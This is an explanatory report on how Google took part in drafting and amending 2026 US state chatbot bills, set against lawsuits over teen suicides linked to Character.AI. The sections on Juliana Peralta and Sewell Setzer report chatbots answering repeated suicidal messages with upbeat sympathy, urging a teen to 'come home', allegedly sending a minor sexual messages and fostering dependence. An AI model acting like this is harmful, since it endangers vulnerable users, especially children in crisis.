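# Google's part in drafting state AI chatbot laws

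## The deaths, the lawsuits and the turn to state law

In 2026 legislators in most US states considered bills on AI chatbots. The bills followed a series of lawsuits by parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using chatbots. Google, which runs the Gemini chatbot and was a defendant in several of those lawsuits, supported some of the bills and proposed wording for at least one. NPR drew attention to Google's role in a September 2026 report. This account relies on other sources, chiefly bill texts, hearing records and written testimony.

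### Juliana Peralta

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide on 8 November 2023. She had been using Character.AI since that August. The app lets people exchange messages with AI characters, many of them modelled on figures from games, films and books. Her parents, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, sued in federal court in Colorado in mid-September 2025. The defendants were the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The parties agreed to settle less than four months later, so no court ruled on whether the app contributed to her death.

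Some of the facts do not depend on the complaint. For *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025), a Washington Post reporter read 300 pages of Juliana's conversations with a chatbot called Hero, based on a character in the video game Omori. She told it that she felt left out by her friends, and later that she was thinking of suicide. Hero's replies were affectionate and stayed optimistic as her messages grew darker. In one reply, it told her to stop thinking of "solutions like that" and said the two of them would work through it together. CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (December 2025) draws on the same conversations and counts 55 occasions on which she told Hero she felt suicidal. At the time, Character.AI had no pop-up directing users who expressed suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. A company spokesperson confirmed to the Post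 that it added one around October 2024, about two years after the app's launch. Apple's App Store rated the app as suitable from age 12 when Juliana was using it. According to the police report, the app was open on her phone when officers arrived.

The parents also alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to make children dependent and to persuade Juliana that Hero was "better than human friends", and that the app cut her off from the people who could have helped her. According to the complaint, as reported in The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025), other chatbots on the app sent her sexually explicit messages and continued after she objected. Montoya, who went through the chat records, told CBS News that her daughter never started those exchanges. The published evidence for this part of the case consists of the complaint's excerpts and Montoya's account.

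The logs support the claim that the app failed to respond adequately better than the claim that it isolated her. Hero suggested that she tell people in her life how she felt, and advised her to go to a therapy appointment her mother had made. The appointment was for about a week after the day she died. But the parents alleged that Hero also pressed her repeatedly to keep coming back to the app. Montoya thought sympathy was the wrong response. "She didn't need a pep talk, she needed immediate hospitalization," she told the Post. She wanted a person to step in when a user mentions suicide, according to CBS News' *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide* (2025), and her lawyer asked for the platform to shut down until it was safe for children. Character.AI offered the family its sympathy and replied that it invested "tremendous resources" in safety.

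### Sewell Setzer, Google and the settlements

An earlier case had already made Character.AI known to legislators. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in early 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen, a character in *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) that October against the same defendants. According to court documents summarised in Duffy's CNN article *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, he was messaging the chatbot in the moments before his death, and it encouraged him to "come home" to it. Lawyers for the Peralta family later pointed to a phrase about "shifting" that Sewell and Juliana had both written repeatedly in their journals. The police report on Juliana's death connected the phrase with the idea of moving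 one's consciousness into another reality. People also discuss that idea in online forums, so the shared phrase does not by itself show that the app was the source.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of Garcia's suit, including the wrongful death claim, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported. At that stage a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling settled no facts. But it meant that Google, which had not run the app, had to keep defending itself.

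Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, were Google engineers who left in 2021 after executives judged their chatbot prototype not yet safe for public release, according to CBS News. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire both men, but it did not buy the company. Juliana had died the year before that deal, so her parents had to base their claim against Google on older ties. NTD's *Colorado Parents Sue Google and AI Product After Teen Daughter's Suicide* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which their lawyer, Matthew Bergman, argued that Google was "effectively a co-creator" of the product because Character.AI had been built with Google's infrastructure and money. Google's spokesperson, José Castañeda, answered that the two companies were "completely separate" and that Google had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's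 model. The families also objected to the app's "Teen" rating in Google's app store. Castañeda replied that the International Age Rating Coalition sets those ratings.

On 7 January 2026 court filings showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The Peralta suit was among them, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings described a "settlement in principle" and contained no admission of liability, and that the companies did not disclose the terms. The agreements still needed final drafting and court approval, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026).

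The settlements were a setback for anyone hoping the courts would say what a chatbot company owes to a child. They left open whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot writes, which the two sides had sharply disputed. Character.AI's spokesperson told the Post that users create almost all the characters on the app. The families answered that the company creates the output, because its underlying model largely determines how any character behaves. A statute can settle such a question in advance by specifying who must do what.

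### Why the matter fell to the states

Congress had passed no law on chatbots when the first of these cases reached the courts, and none appears to have become law by early December 2026. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists three federal bills with chatbot provisions, all still pending at the end of August. The KIDS Act had gone furthest, passing the House of Representatives on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). It would require online platforms to adopt "reasonable policies" against certain harms to children and to give parents new controls over several kinds of service, including AI chatbots.

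The bill then met opposition in the Senate, where a bipartisan group wanted a stricter "duty of care", a legal obligation on platforms to prevent harm to children. A Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own in August, some of which dealt with chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* described this as setting up a clash with the House package, which several senators had called "toothless".

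While Congress argued over children's safety, the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. It relied on preemption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. In November 2025 the White House drafted an executive order that would let the federal government sue states with AI laws or withhold money from them, then paused it. President Trump wrote at the time that the country needed a single federal standard instead of "a patchwork of 50 state regulatory regimes". That December he signed a version directing officials to prepare a proposal for a federal law overriding state AI laws. The proposal could not override child-safety protections.

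That exclusion made children's use of chatbots one of the safer subjects for state legislation. It less clearly protected rules that also cover adults, which many chatbot bills contain. Members of Congress kept drafting preemption measures through 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. By December, Congress was less inclined to preempt state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found three serious federal bills on the most advanced AI models, including a revised bill from Trahan, and none would preempt stronger state laws. Before the House vote on the KIDS Act, Representative Frank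 Pallone had also negotiated a change that let states keep stricter rules, and he called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling".

### California's SB 243 and the bills that followed

Five states passed laws specifically on chatbots in 2025: California, New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine. *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), from the privacy policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counted 98 such bills in 34 states by March 2026. It found that Democrats had introduced 53 percent of them and Republicans 46 percent. By November, the count in the Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) had reached nearly 126 bills in 37 states. Governors have signed some of these bills, including Colorado's House Bill 1263.

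Many of the later bills borrowed from California's Senate Bill 243, sponsored by State Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat. The legislature passed it in September 2025, days before the Peralta family sued, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it the following month. In the week the bill passed, the Federal Trade Commission announced an inquiry into child safety on AI companions from Alphabet, Meta, Character.AI and others.

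SB 243 applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems able to simulate a social relationship with a user, whatever their makers built them to do. Many general-purpose assistants can do that, so the law exempts certain uses, such as customer service, research assistance and workplace productivity. Companies that run companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to a machine, remind minors of this every three hours, and have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, such as a referral to a crisis hotline. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue.

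The crisis procedure is meant for conversations like Juliana's with Hero, but it is less clear whether a referral would have helped her. When CBS News journalists tested Character.AI in late 2025 and wrote that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared, but they could close it and keep chatting for as long as they liked. The Future of Privacy Forum found that many of the 2026 bills would require a referral once a user expresses distress, but none would make the chatbot end a risky conversation automatically.

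The 2026 bills went beyond California's in other respects, adding restrictions on features that encourage users to stay longer, controls for parents, and limits on using children's conversations for advertising or for training AI models. The Forum, which had counted 13 lawsuits by March, traced much of this to them because the parents had complained of the same things: designs that foster emotional dependence, and missing age checks and parental controls. A company's own policy does not easily solve the problem of age checks. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended conversations for users under 18, but CBS News found soon afterwards that users could easily lie about their age and reach the adult version.

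### How a state bill becomes law

A bill needs a sponsor, a member of the legislature who introduces it. Anyone can propose the idea or write the first draft, though lawyers on the legislature's staff normally put the text into statutory form. Leaders of the chamber then assign the bill to a committee that handles its subject. The committee usually holds a public hearing, where companies, advocacy groups, officials and private citizens can speak or submit written testimony. Its members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber, which can amend it again before a final vote.

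The other chamber then goes through much the same process, except in Nebraska, which has only one. If the two chambers pass different texts, they must agree on a single version before the bill goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. In most states a bill also becomes law if the governor does nothing for a set number of days. Gluck and Fryc's table from the end of August shows bills at different stages. Pennsylvania's SB 1090 had passed one chamber. New York's S 9408, on chatbots in toys, had passed both, but the governor had not yet signed it. Arizona's HB 2311 had passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it.

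Only legislators can formally offer an amendment, so an outsider who wants to change a bill has to persuade one of them. The best time is often before the bill is introduced, when a sponsor is looking for a text to start from and nobody has taken a public position on the wording. After that, companies and advocacy groups meet the sponsor or committee staff and send them redlines, which are copies of the bill with proposed changes marked. They can do so again in the second chamber, where a late amendment may get little public discussion. Testimony at a hearing, including Google's on several of the chatbot bills, becomes part of the public record, but a redline sent by email generally doesn't unless the sponsor mentions it or someone obtains it through a records request. In many states the legislature is partly exempt from such requests. As a result, it can be hard to establish who wrote a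 particular phrase in a statute.

### Terms in the bills

State bills use different names for similar things, so a single set of terms makes them easier to compare. The operator is the company that makes a chatbot available to the public and must obey the law. In the Peralta case, that would be Character Technologies.

Bills differ most in the products they cover. A conversational AI service is a public AI system that primarily simulates human conversation. An AI companion is a narrower category, covering systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Character.AI's Hero fits both descriptions, while a general assistant such as Gemini fits the first more easily than the second. Some bills also contain an embedded-feature exemption for chatbots built into another application, such as a help function inside a shopping app.

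Many duties apply only towards minors, and an operator often cannot see who is typing. A bill's knowledge standard sets how sure the operator must be that a user is a minor before those duties apply. A standard that requires more certainty lets a company avoid most of them by never asking about age, while a looser one pushes companies to find out, which reduces everyone's privacy. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made that objection to the KIDS Act, predicting that platforms would turn to identity documents and facial scans. Some bills further limit certain duties to account holders, meaning users who have or open an account or profile, so those duties don't cover someone who uses a chatbot without signing in.

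Most bills let the state attorney general bring a case. A private right of action lets an injured person sue under the statute without waiting for the state to act. A developer exemption shields the maker of an AI model when a third party's chatbot breaks the law. This exemption matters most to companies such as Google that supply models to other businesses and also run their own chatbots.

A model bill is draft legislation that a company or group offers to legislators in several states. If sponsors adopt it, the same definitions and exemptions can appear in states whose legislators have never spoken to one another.

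## How Google takes part in writing the bills

The strongest way for a company to influence a bill is to supply the full text for a legislator to introduce. It can also propose amendments, negotiate privately with the sponsor, or only endorse the bill in public. Each requires different evidence. In February and March 2026, Google endorsed chatbot bills in Nebraska, Hawaii, Arizona and Idaho. It also submitted written amendments in Hawaii, and its representative in Nebraska confirmed that he had met the sponsor. The hearing records do not prove that Google supplied the full text of any of these bills, but the bills share long passages, and an Arizona newsletter reported that Google wrote a different bill in the same session, on children who appear in online videos.

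### Nebraska: talks with the sponsor

Senator Eliot Bostar introduced Nebraska's bill, LB 1185, on 21 January 2026. He sits on the Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee, which heard the bill on 9 February. According to the transcript, the Nebraska Legislature's *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee February 9, 2026* (2026), Bostar described the bill as a narrow response to the risks chatbots pose to minors. Senator Brad von Gillern had just received a letter from TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, and asked who TechNet was and whether it had brought Bostar the bill.

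Bostar replied that it had started with "my own interest in the subject", after some troubling events involving chatbots. He said he had then worked with the industry, and with people who "work around the industry", to find suitable legislation. He did not say whether any of them had given him a draft, and nobody asked again. He also handed out an amendment, AM2027, which he said represented work by his office "with industry and other stakeholders", whom he did not name.

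Tim Hruza testified on the bill for Google and thanked Bostar, its sponsor, for "the conversations we've had since its introduction". He told Senator Bob Hallstrom that these had been face to face. Google was therefore talking to Bostar during the same few weeks that Bostar's office was working on AM2027. It is less clear whether Google asked for anything in the amendment, since Hruza mentioned no requests. His remark also leaves open whether Google had contact with Bostar before the bill was introduced.

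Hruza read parts of a letter in which Google's Kate Charlet praised the bill's limits on sexual content and romantic personas, its disclosures to minors, its ban on reward schemes and its tools for parents. Google wanted the law to set a "consistent responsibility floor" across the industry, and said it already had its own safeguards for users under 18. Hruza did not ask the committee for any changes.

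Tech Nebraska, which represents technology companies under the umbrella of the state's chamber of commerce, and the Greater Omaha Chamber also supported the bill. Both liked that only the attorney general could enforce it and that it protected the developers of AI models. The Omaha group's lobbyist, Jennifer Creager, said the penalties gave some members slight pause. The other supporter was Mary Pipher, a clinical psychologist who had not known the bill was on the agenda. She wanted it passed because children were using chatbots as therapists. Nobody spoke against the bill, and the committee had received twelve letters in favour, one against and one neutral.

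The committee voted 8–0 to send the bill to the full legislature with a later amendment, AM2094. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists seven changes. One exempts chatbots that a business uses solely for customer service, which is close to what Emily Allen of Tech Nebraska had requested at the hearing. Others reword the definition of an operator and the developer exemption. The statement does not identify who proposed any of the changes.

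An exemption that suits technology companies may also have come from someone else. At the same hearing, Senator Tanya Storer offered a similar customer-service exemption for her own chatbot bill, LB 1083. Hallstrom asked whose concerns it addressed, and she said several industries had raised the point, led, she thought, by the banks. In April the legislature passed LB 525 after adding provisions of LB 1185 to it, according to LegiScan's *NE LB525* (2026).

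### Hawaii: amendments by page and line

On 10 February, the day after the Nebraska hearing, two Hawaii Senate committees took up SB 3001. Nahelani Parsons submitted a letter of support on behalf of Google's government affairs team. The legislature published it with the other submissions in a packet that opens with the *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026).

The letter ends with eight recommended amendments. Each has a page number and a reason, all but one have line numbers, and several include replacement text. Google wanted chatbots to remind minors every three hours, instead of every hour, that they were talking to a machine. It said this would match California and New York law and avoid "an unworkable patchwork of laws across the 50 states". Its other requests would have narrowed the range of products and users covered, removed several duties, changed the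 clause on parental tools, deleted a clause on enforcement and given companies a year to prepare.

After the committees revised the bill, Google wrote again for the Senate Judiciary Committee's 4 March hearing. That letter is in the packet headed by the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). Google still supported the bill but now wanted two other changes: new wording for the developer exemption, and a definition of "targeted advertising" that excluded ads based on what people do on an operator's own sites.

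Google did not repeat any of its eight February requests in March. It may have obtained some of them or given up on others, but at least one had clearly failed. Google had asked the committees to delete a clause that treated any violation as an unfair or deceptive practice, because it thought the clause would let individuals sue. The state's consumer protection office instead wanted a clause tied to chapter 480, the consumer protection law that it helps enforce. The revised bill kept the clause and cited chapter 480.

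Google's March request on advertising also stemmed from a request by the consumer protection office, which in February had asked for limits on the data companies collect. The revised bill set such limits for minors and banned using their data for targeted advertising, and Google then tried to define "targeted advertising". The attorney general's department also recommended deleting the whole list of human-like statements that chatbots must not make to minors, because parts of it were vague and might infringe free speech. Google had praised that part of the bill.

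It is therefore normal for interested parties in Hawaii to submit redlines, and the practice is unusually open because anyone can compare Google's requests with later versions of the bill. There is no such document for the Nebraska hearing, where the sponsor summarised the outcome of his talks with industry in one sentence.

### Arizona, Idaho and Colorado

In Arizona, Representative Tony Rivero introduced HB 2311 on 15 January, according to FastDemocracy's *artificial intelligence service; disclosures; requirements* (2026). A House committee heard the bill on 12 February and approved it unanimously. *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace* (Sievers, 2026) reports that Google's Colin Larson supported the bill and told members that Google already had all the safeguards it required. If so, the bill would have required little change from Google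 while imposing the same rules on competitors that lacked those safeguards. Rivero said that his approach "does not shut teens and children out" of generative AI. Google argued similarly in Nebraska and Hawaii for laws that protect children in the online world instead of keeping them out of it. This similarity is weak evidence that Google helped draft the bill, since sponsors often repeat their supporters' arguments.

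Google was more conspicuous in Idaho, mainly because few others took part. Senator Ben Toews presented S 1297 to the Senate State Affairs Committee on 13 February. According to the Idaho Legislature's *Minutes Senate State Affairs Committee* (2026), he wanted to protect children from AI, including by making chatbots disclose what they were. The minutes mention no outside author. The committee returned to the bill a week later, in an 18-minute meeting that also dealt with three other measures. When another senator asked whether other parts of the country had similar laws, Toews said several states were addressing the issue. Elizabeth Criner then testified for Google. She is the only witness on the bill in the Idaho Legislature's minutes of that meeting. According to KIVI-TV's *Idaho Senate committee advances AI safety bill aimed at protecting minors online*, she argued that the bill would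 set consistent safety standards for the industry.

Criner was again the only witness on the bill at the House committee hearing, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Minutes House Business Committee* (2026). On 25 March, committee members asked how the bill defined an operator and an account holder and how companies would identify minors, questions central to what it covers. The Idaho Legislature's *Statement of Purpose* (2026) for S 1297 lists Toews and Representative Jaron Crane as contacts, and a disclaimer attributes the statement to "a proponent of the bill", who is unnamed. These records do not establish who drafted S 1297, but they show that no witness publicly criticized the text in either committee.

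Colorado's HB 1263 contains much of the same text, but Google did not testify at either of the main committee hearings. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB26-1263* (2026) lists the witnesses who spoke in the House on 26 March. Supporters included the state's parent-teacher association and several health groups. Cynthia Montoya, Juliana Peralta's mother, spoke against the bill. She opposed it again in the Senate on 5 May, and the General Assembly's witness list for that hearing does not include Google either. These lists omit written testimony and private meetings, so Google could have lobbied on HB 1263 without appearing in them.

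### The shared text

The Arizona Legislature's *artificial intelligence service; disclosures; requirements* (2026), the text of HB 2311 as Rivero introduced it, covers publicly accessible software that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026) and the Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) use the same definition, apart from punctuation. All three list the same six exemptions in the same order, from tools for developers and researchers to software that a business uses only internally. Idaho adds a seventh for services available only under a business contract.

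The rules on minors match just as closely. All three bills forbid "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" if the operator intends them to increase engagement. The bills also list the same four examples of statements that might lead a minor to mistake a chatbot for a person, including simulated emotional dependence and role-play of a romance between an adult and a minor.

The Arizona and Idaho bills share two drafting slips in their clause on rewards that Nebraska's version doesn't have. Both bills define a minor as someone whom the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, to be under 18, but the clause repeats that test by applying to an operator that knows or is reasonably certain that an account holder is a minor. The clause also switches from "account holder" to "user", a word that neither bill defines. Two drafters working independently would be unlikely to make both slips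 in the same sentence, so the slips are better evidence of a common source than shared sensible wording, which can spread on its merits.

The Hawaii Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), introduced two days after Nebraska's bill, contains most of this text and adds stricter rules. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) has the six exemptions and a similar definition, but its drafters reworked more of the rest. The table compares the bills as introduced with the changes Google asked Hawaii to make in February.

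| Clause | Arizona, Nebraska and Idaho | Hawaii | Google's request in Hawaii | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders to minors during long sessions | Every three hours | Every hour | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Minors who use a chatbot without an account | Outside the duties to minors | Covered as guests | Leave guests out | Covered as users |
| Systems integrated into another platform | Not in the definition | In the definition | Take them out | Not in the definition |
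| Age below which parents must have account tools | 13 | 16 | Amend the clause | 13 |
| Violation counts as an unfair or deceptive practice | No such clause | Yes | Delete | Yes |
| Annual report on crisis referrals | None | Yes | No change | Yes |

The definition in Hawaii's SB 3001 includes any system "integrated into" another application, but the list below it exempts a feature within another application. A drafter starting from scratch would be unlikely to write both. It looks as though someone took the shared text, inserted a broader definition and left the old exemption in place. Google probably did not write the version of the bill that reached the committees, because it spent much of its first letter trying to remove the additions.

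Google's requests would have brought Hawaii's bill closer to the Arizona, Nebraska and Idaho bills, which already contained its positions on reminders, guests and integrated systems. This shows that the text those three bills shared suited Google, and is consistent with Google having written it. It is also consistent with TechNet or another company with similar interests having written the text, and Google then adopting it as its standard.

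Arizona, Nebraska and Hawaii introduced their bills within nine days of one another. Legislatures publish their bills online, so staff in Nebraska and Hawaii could have copied Arizona's. Given how close the dates are, it seems more likely that a draft was already circulating before the sessions began, but the bills alone can't confirm this. The name of the legislative drafter on Colorado's bill doesn't settle the question either, because the sponsors may have supplied the text.

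Legislators also copy from enacted laws without any help from lobbyists, which is enough to explain why the reporting clause in the Hawaii and Colorado bills closely follows one in California's SB 243. That California clause requires operators to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year.

Google's testimony shows clearer signs of a common script. In Nebraska and Hawaii, it gave the same four reasons for supporting the bill in almost the same words, and both times concluded that it provided the "rules of the road". One reason fitted Nebraska's bill better than Hawaii's. Google praised Hawaii's SB 3001 for giving tools to the parents of children under 13, although the bill then before the committees set the age at 16. The company evidently prepared one case for a standard bill and used it in both states.

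One phrase connects Google with a specific change in Nebraska. The bills define a conversational AI "service", and AM2094 corrected "system" to "service" in one place in LB 1185. But the same amendment added the undefined term "conversational artificial intelligence system" to the developer exemption. Google's March redraft of Hawaii's developer exemption contains the identical phrase. Google had been talking to Nebraska's sponsor, so it is a plausible source of the phrase in both states, but another lobbyist active in both could just as easily have supplied it.

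### The charge of a playbook

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined the five bills above and a sixth, Georgia's SB 540. It found that all six were similar in structure to Oregon's newly passed SB 1546 but added protections for companies. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. The bills also restricted who could sue an operator, and their wording let an operator avoid its duties towards minors when it had not confirmed a user's age. Transformer concluded that the similar wording suggested some form of coordination.

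The comparison with Oregon is weak evidence of where the text began. Oregon's legislature passed its bill in March, weeks after the Arizona, Nebraska, Hawaii and Idaho bills were public. Those bills and Oregon's may draw on the same earlier text, but their sponsors could not have started from the version Oregon passed.

Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told Transformer that the bills followed "a well-documented playbook". She said lobbyists supply full texts and amendments, then use other groups to "manufacture the appearance of local support". Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which was promoting an alternative in Hawaii, worried that legislators would believe they had solved the problem when minors were still unprotected.

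The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, replied. Its vice president Koustubh Bagchi said he had not seen any model bill. He described Google as "consistent on what they want to see" when it works with lawmakers on individual provisions. Such work could explain much of the bills' common wording even without a complete draft, but it explains less well the wording that bills already shared when legislators introduced them. Bagchi was speaking only of what he had seen himself. Google and the sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's part in shaping the bills.

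The amendments in Connolly's account are on the public record in Hawaii, and Transformer reported that Google suggested further changes there at a House hearing on 18 March. Her claim about other groups is harder to assess. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) reported that Google had organised opposition to a California privacy bill, AB 566, behind the scenes. That makes it plausible that Google used the same tactic on chatbot bills, but does not show that it did. In Nebraska, the two business groups made similar arguments for a bill that Google also supported, but their members had their own reasons to prefer limited enforcement. Nothing in their testimony indicates that Google had asked them to testify.

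The best evidence of Google writing a complete bill concerns a subject other than chatbots. During the same session, Arizona's legislature considered HB 2192, which would require parents who earn money from online videos of their children to put some of it in a trust. The newsletter Arizona Agenda reported that Google, which owns YouTube, wrote the bill. It did not cite a draft or an email, but remarks by the two people closest to the bill support the claim. Larson told legislators that it was "model legislation" and that Arkansas, Illinois and Utah had passed the same protections. The sponsor, Representative Julie Willoughby, defended the industry's role, telling the newsletter that companies were "the best ones to kind of bring that forward" because they knew how creators were paid.

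HB 2192 also shows how authorship can affect a bill's content. The bill requires parents to save the money and lets grown children sue their parents to have videos removed, but they cannot sue the platform. Representative Nancy Gutierrez, a Democrat, had introduced bills to protect child performers for three years without success in a Republican-controlled legislature. She said that neither Google nor Willoughby had consulted her, and Willoughby said she had not known of the earlier bills.

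Google provided Arizona with a whole bill, HB 2192, in the same session in which it supported HB 2311. That makes it more plausible that Google had also supplied text for a chatbot bill. But Larson openly described HB 2192 as model legislation, and Sievers' account of Larson's testimony on HB 2311 contains no such remark.

### Lobbying records

Lobbying disclosures confirm Google's interest in chatbot bills. Google spent more than $3 million on lobbying in California's capital in 2025, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules*, and listed AB 1064, which would have restricted companion chatbots for children, among the bills it had worked on. Meta spent nearly $5 million and also listed the bill. These totals cover all of the companies' lobbying, and the disclosures do not show whether a company wanted to defeat a bill or reword it.

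Google also courted state legislators before the 2026 legislative sessions. Jacobin's *Google Paid to Fete Key Lawmakers at a Secret Summit* (2025) described a three-day event in late October 2025 and reported that Google paid upwards of $2,000 to cover a legislator's attendance. Reporters obtained public records showing hotel rooms that cost up to $500 a night and a party at Wrigley Field, the Chicago baseball stadium. The event covered AI among other issues. Such hospitality gives a company access to legislators, but the article did not connect the event with the sponsor of any chatbot bill.

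### A divided industry

Google's support for SB 3001 put it at odds with much of its industry. The trade associations NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill, and TechNet raised concerns. The Chamber of Progress objected to its knowledge standard, and Bagchi made the same privacy argument to Transformer that the Electronic Frontier Foundation made against the KIDS Act. This opposition suggests that Google was not directing its trade groups in Hawaii.

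Aidgentic, a smaller company that builds AI tools for small and midsize businesses, had a different complaint. It opposed SB 3001 in the packet headed by the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, arguing that a local business using a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google cannot repair faults in that model, so the model's maker should be liable. The developer exemption, which Google wanted to reword in March, instead puts the risk on the business that runs the chatbot.

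In California, OpenAI instead worked with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, on a ballot initiative, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported. The initiative would have added protections for users under 18, including bans on advertising aimed at children and on selling their data. Critics saw it as an attempt to head off stricter rules.

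### Advocates' model bills

Google's critics write legislation too. The Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, drafted the People-First Model Chatbot Bill for states to adopt. More than 70 organisations had endorsed it when Bloomberg Government wrote about it. The bill would classify chatbots as products, which would make it easier to apply the law that holds manufacturers responsible for defects. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, offers any state lawmaker the group's own model bill and help with legislation.

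These groups publish their texts under their own names, so anyone can check how much of a bill came from them. Advocates sometimes also work directly with sponsors. Right after the hearing on LB 1185, the same Nebraska committee heard Storer's LB 1083, which would require large AI developers and chatbot providers to publish safety plans. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that helps legislators write AI policy, told the committee he had worked with Storer and another senator to develop it.

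## Which chatbots the laws cover

The most important passage in the text shared by the Arizona, Nebraska, Idaho and Colorado bills is the definition of a conversational AI service, because a company whose product falls outside it has no duties under the law. States use different tests for coverage, so the same assistant can be covered in one state and not in another. In Nebraska and Colorado, coverage depends on what a chatbot mainly does; in California, on what it is able to do; and in Hawaii's final text, on what its maker designed it to do.

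### The basic definition

Nebraska's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (LB 1185, 2026) uses the shared definition, which covers AI software that is open to the public and "primarily simulates" human conversation. Colorado's legislature later required the communication to be "adaptive", which probably leaves out bots that only play back fixed replies.

The Nebraska bill does not explain what public access means. Colorado's attorney general proposed a definition in August 2026, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Under this draft, a chatbot is accessible to the public if a company offers it directly to consumers, even if they have to sign up or pay, but not if the company restricts it to its own workforce. The public could comment until 26 October, according to the Colorado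 Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The word "primarily" is harder to apply. People use general assistants such as Gemini and ChatGPT to write code, plan holidays and check homework, so a company could argue that conversation is only how people operate the product. A regulator could answer that the product does everything through conversation. In its comments on the Colorado rules, NetChoice asked the department to exclude general-purpose productivity tools and customer-service functions, arguing that the law was mainly concerned with companion-style services marketed to consumers. If the department agreed, the makers of most general assistants could try to present them as productivity tools.

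That argument would be awkward for Google after its testimony in Hawaii. Google praised the bill in its February letter, which is in the packet headed by the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, but objected that one of the duties was "not technically feasible" for its products. Google evidently expected the bill to apply to Gemini in some form.

A chatbot can also fall outside these laws if nobody counts as its operator. In Nebraska's bill, an operator is someone who "develops and makes available" the service. A business that puts another company's chatbot on its website makes it available but didn't develop it, and the company that developed it may never offer it to the public itself. Hawaii's bill originally avoided this gap by using "or" instead of "and", but its final text uses "and".

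App stores and search engines, both of which Google runs, don't become operators just by providing access to a chatbot. Under this clause, Google would not have been an operator of Character.AI simply because people could download the app from its store. The clause would not apply to Gemini, which Google develops and offers itself.

### Five of the exemptions

Nebraska's bill lists six exemptions. If a product meets any one of them, its operator is exempt from every duty in the bill, including the duty to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line.

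Tools for developers and researchers are exempt if their makers primarily designed and marketed them for that use. An example would be a console where programmers try out a model before building a product on it. The exemption applies no matter who uses the tool, so a teenager who confides in such a console has none of the law's protections.

The exemption for chatbots designed to cover "a narrow and discrete topic" is vaguer. It clearly covers a bot that only gives train times, but probably not a tutor that helps with every school subject. NetChoice told a Hawaii House committee in March that the phrase provided no workable standard, and that the law could reach tutoring tools, medical triage assistants and legal self-help services. Its letter is in a packet that opens with testimony from the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026).

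NetChoice worried that the exemption might exclude harmless products, but it might also cover dangerous ones. A chatbot that discusses only a user's anxiety arguably has a narrow topic. Colorado's House addressed this in its 20 April version of HB 1263, *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). That version withheld the exemption from any chatbot that can produce sexually explicit material or "maintain dialogue" about suicide or self-harm.

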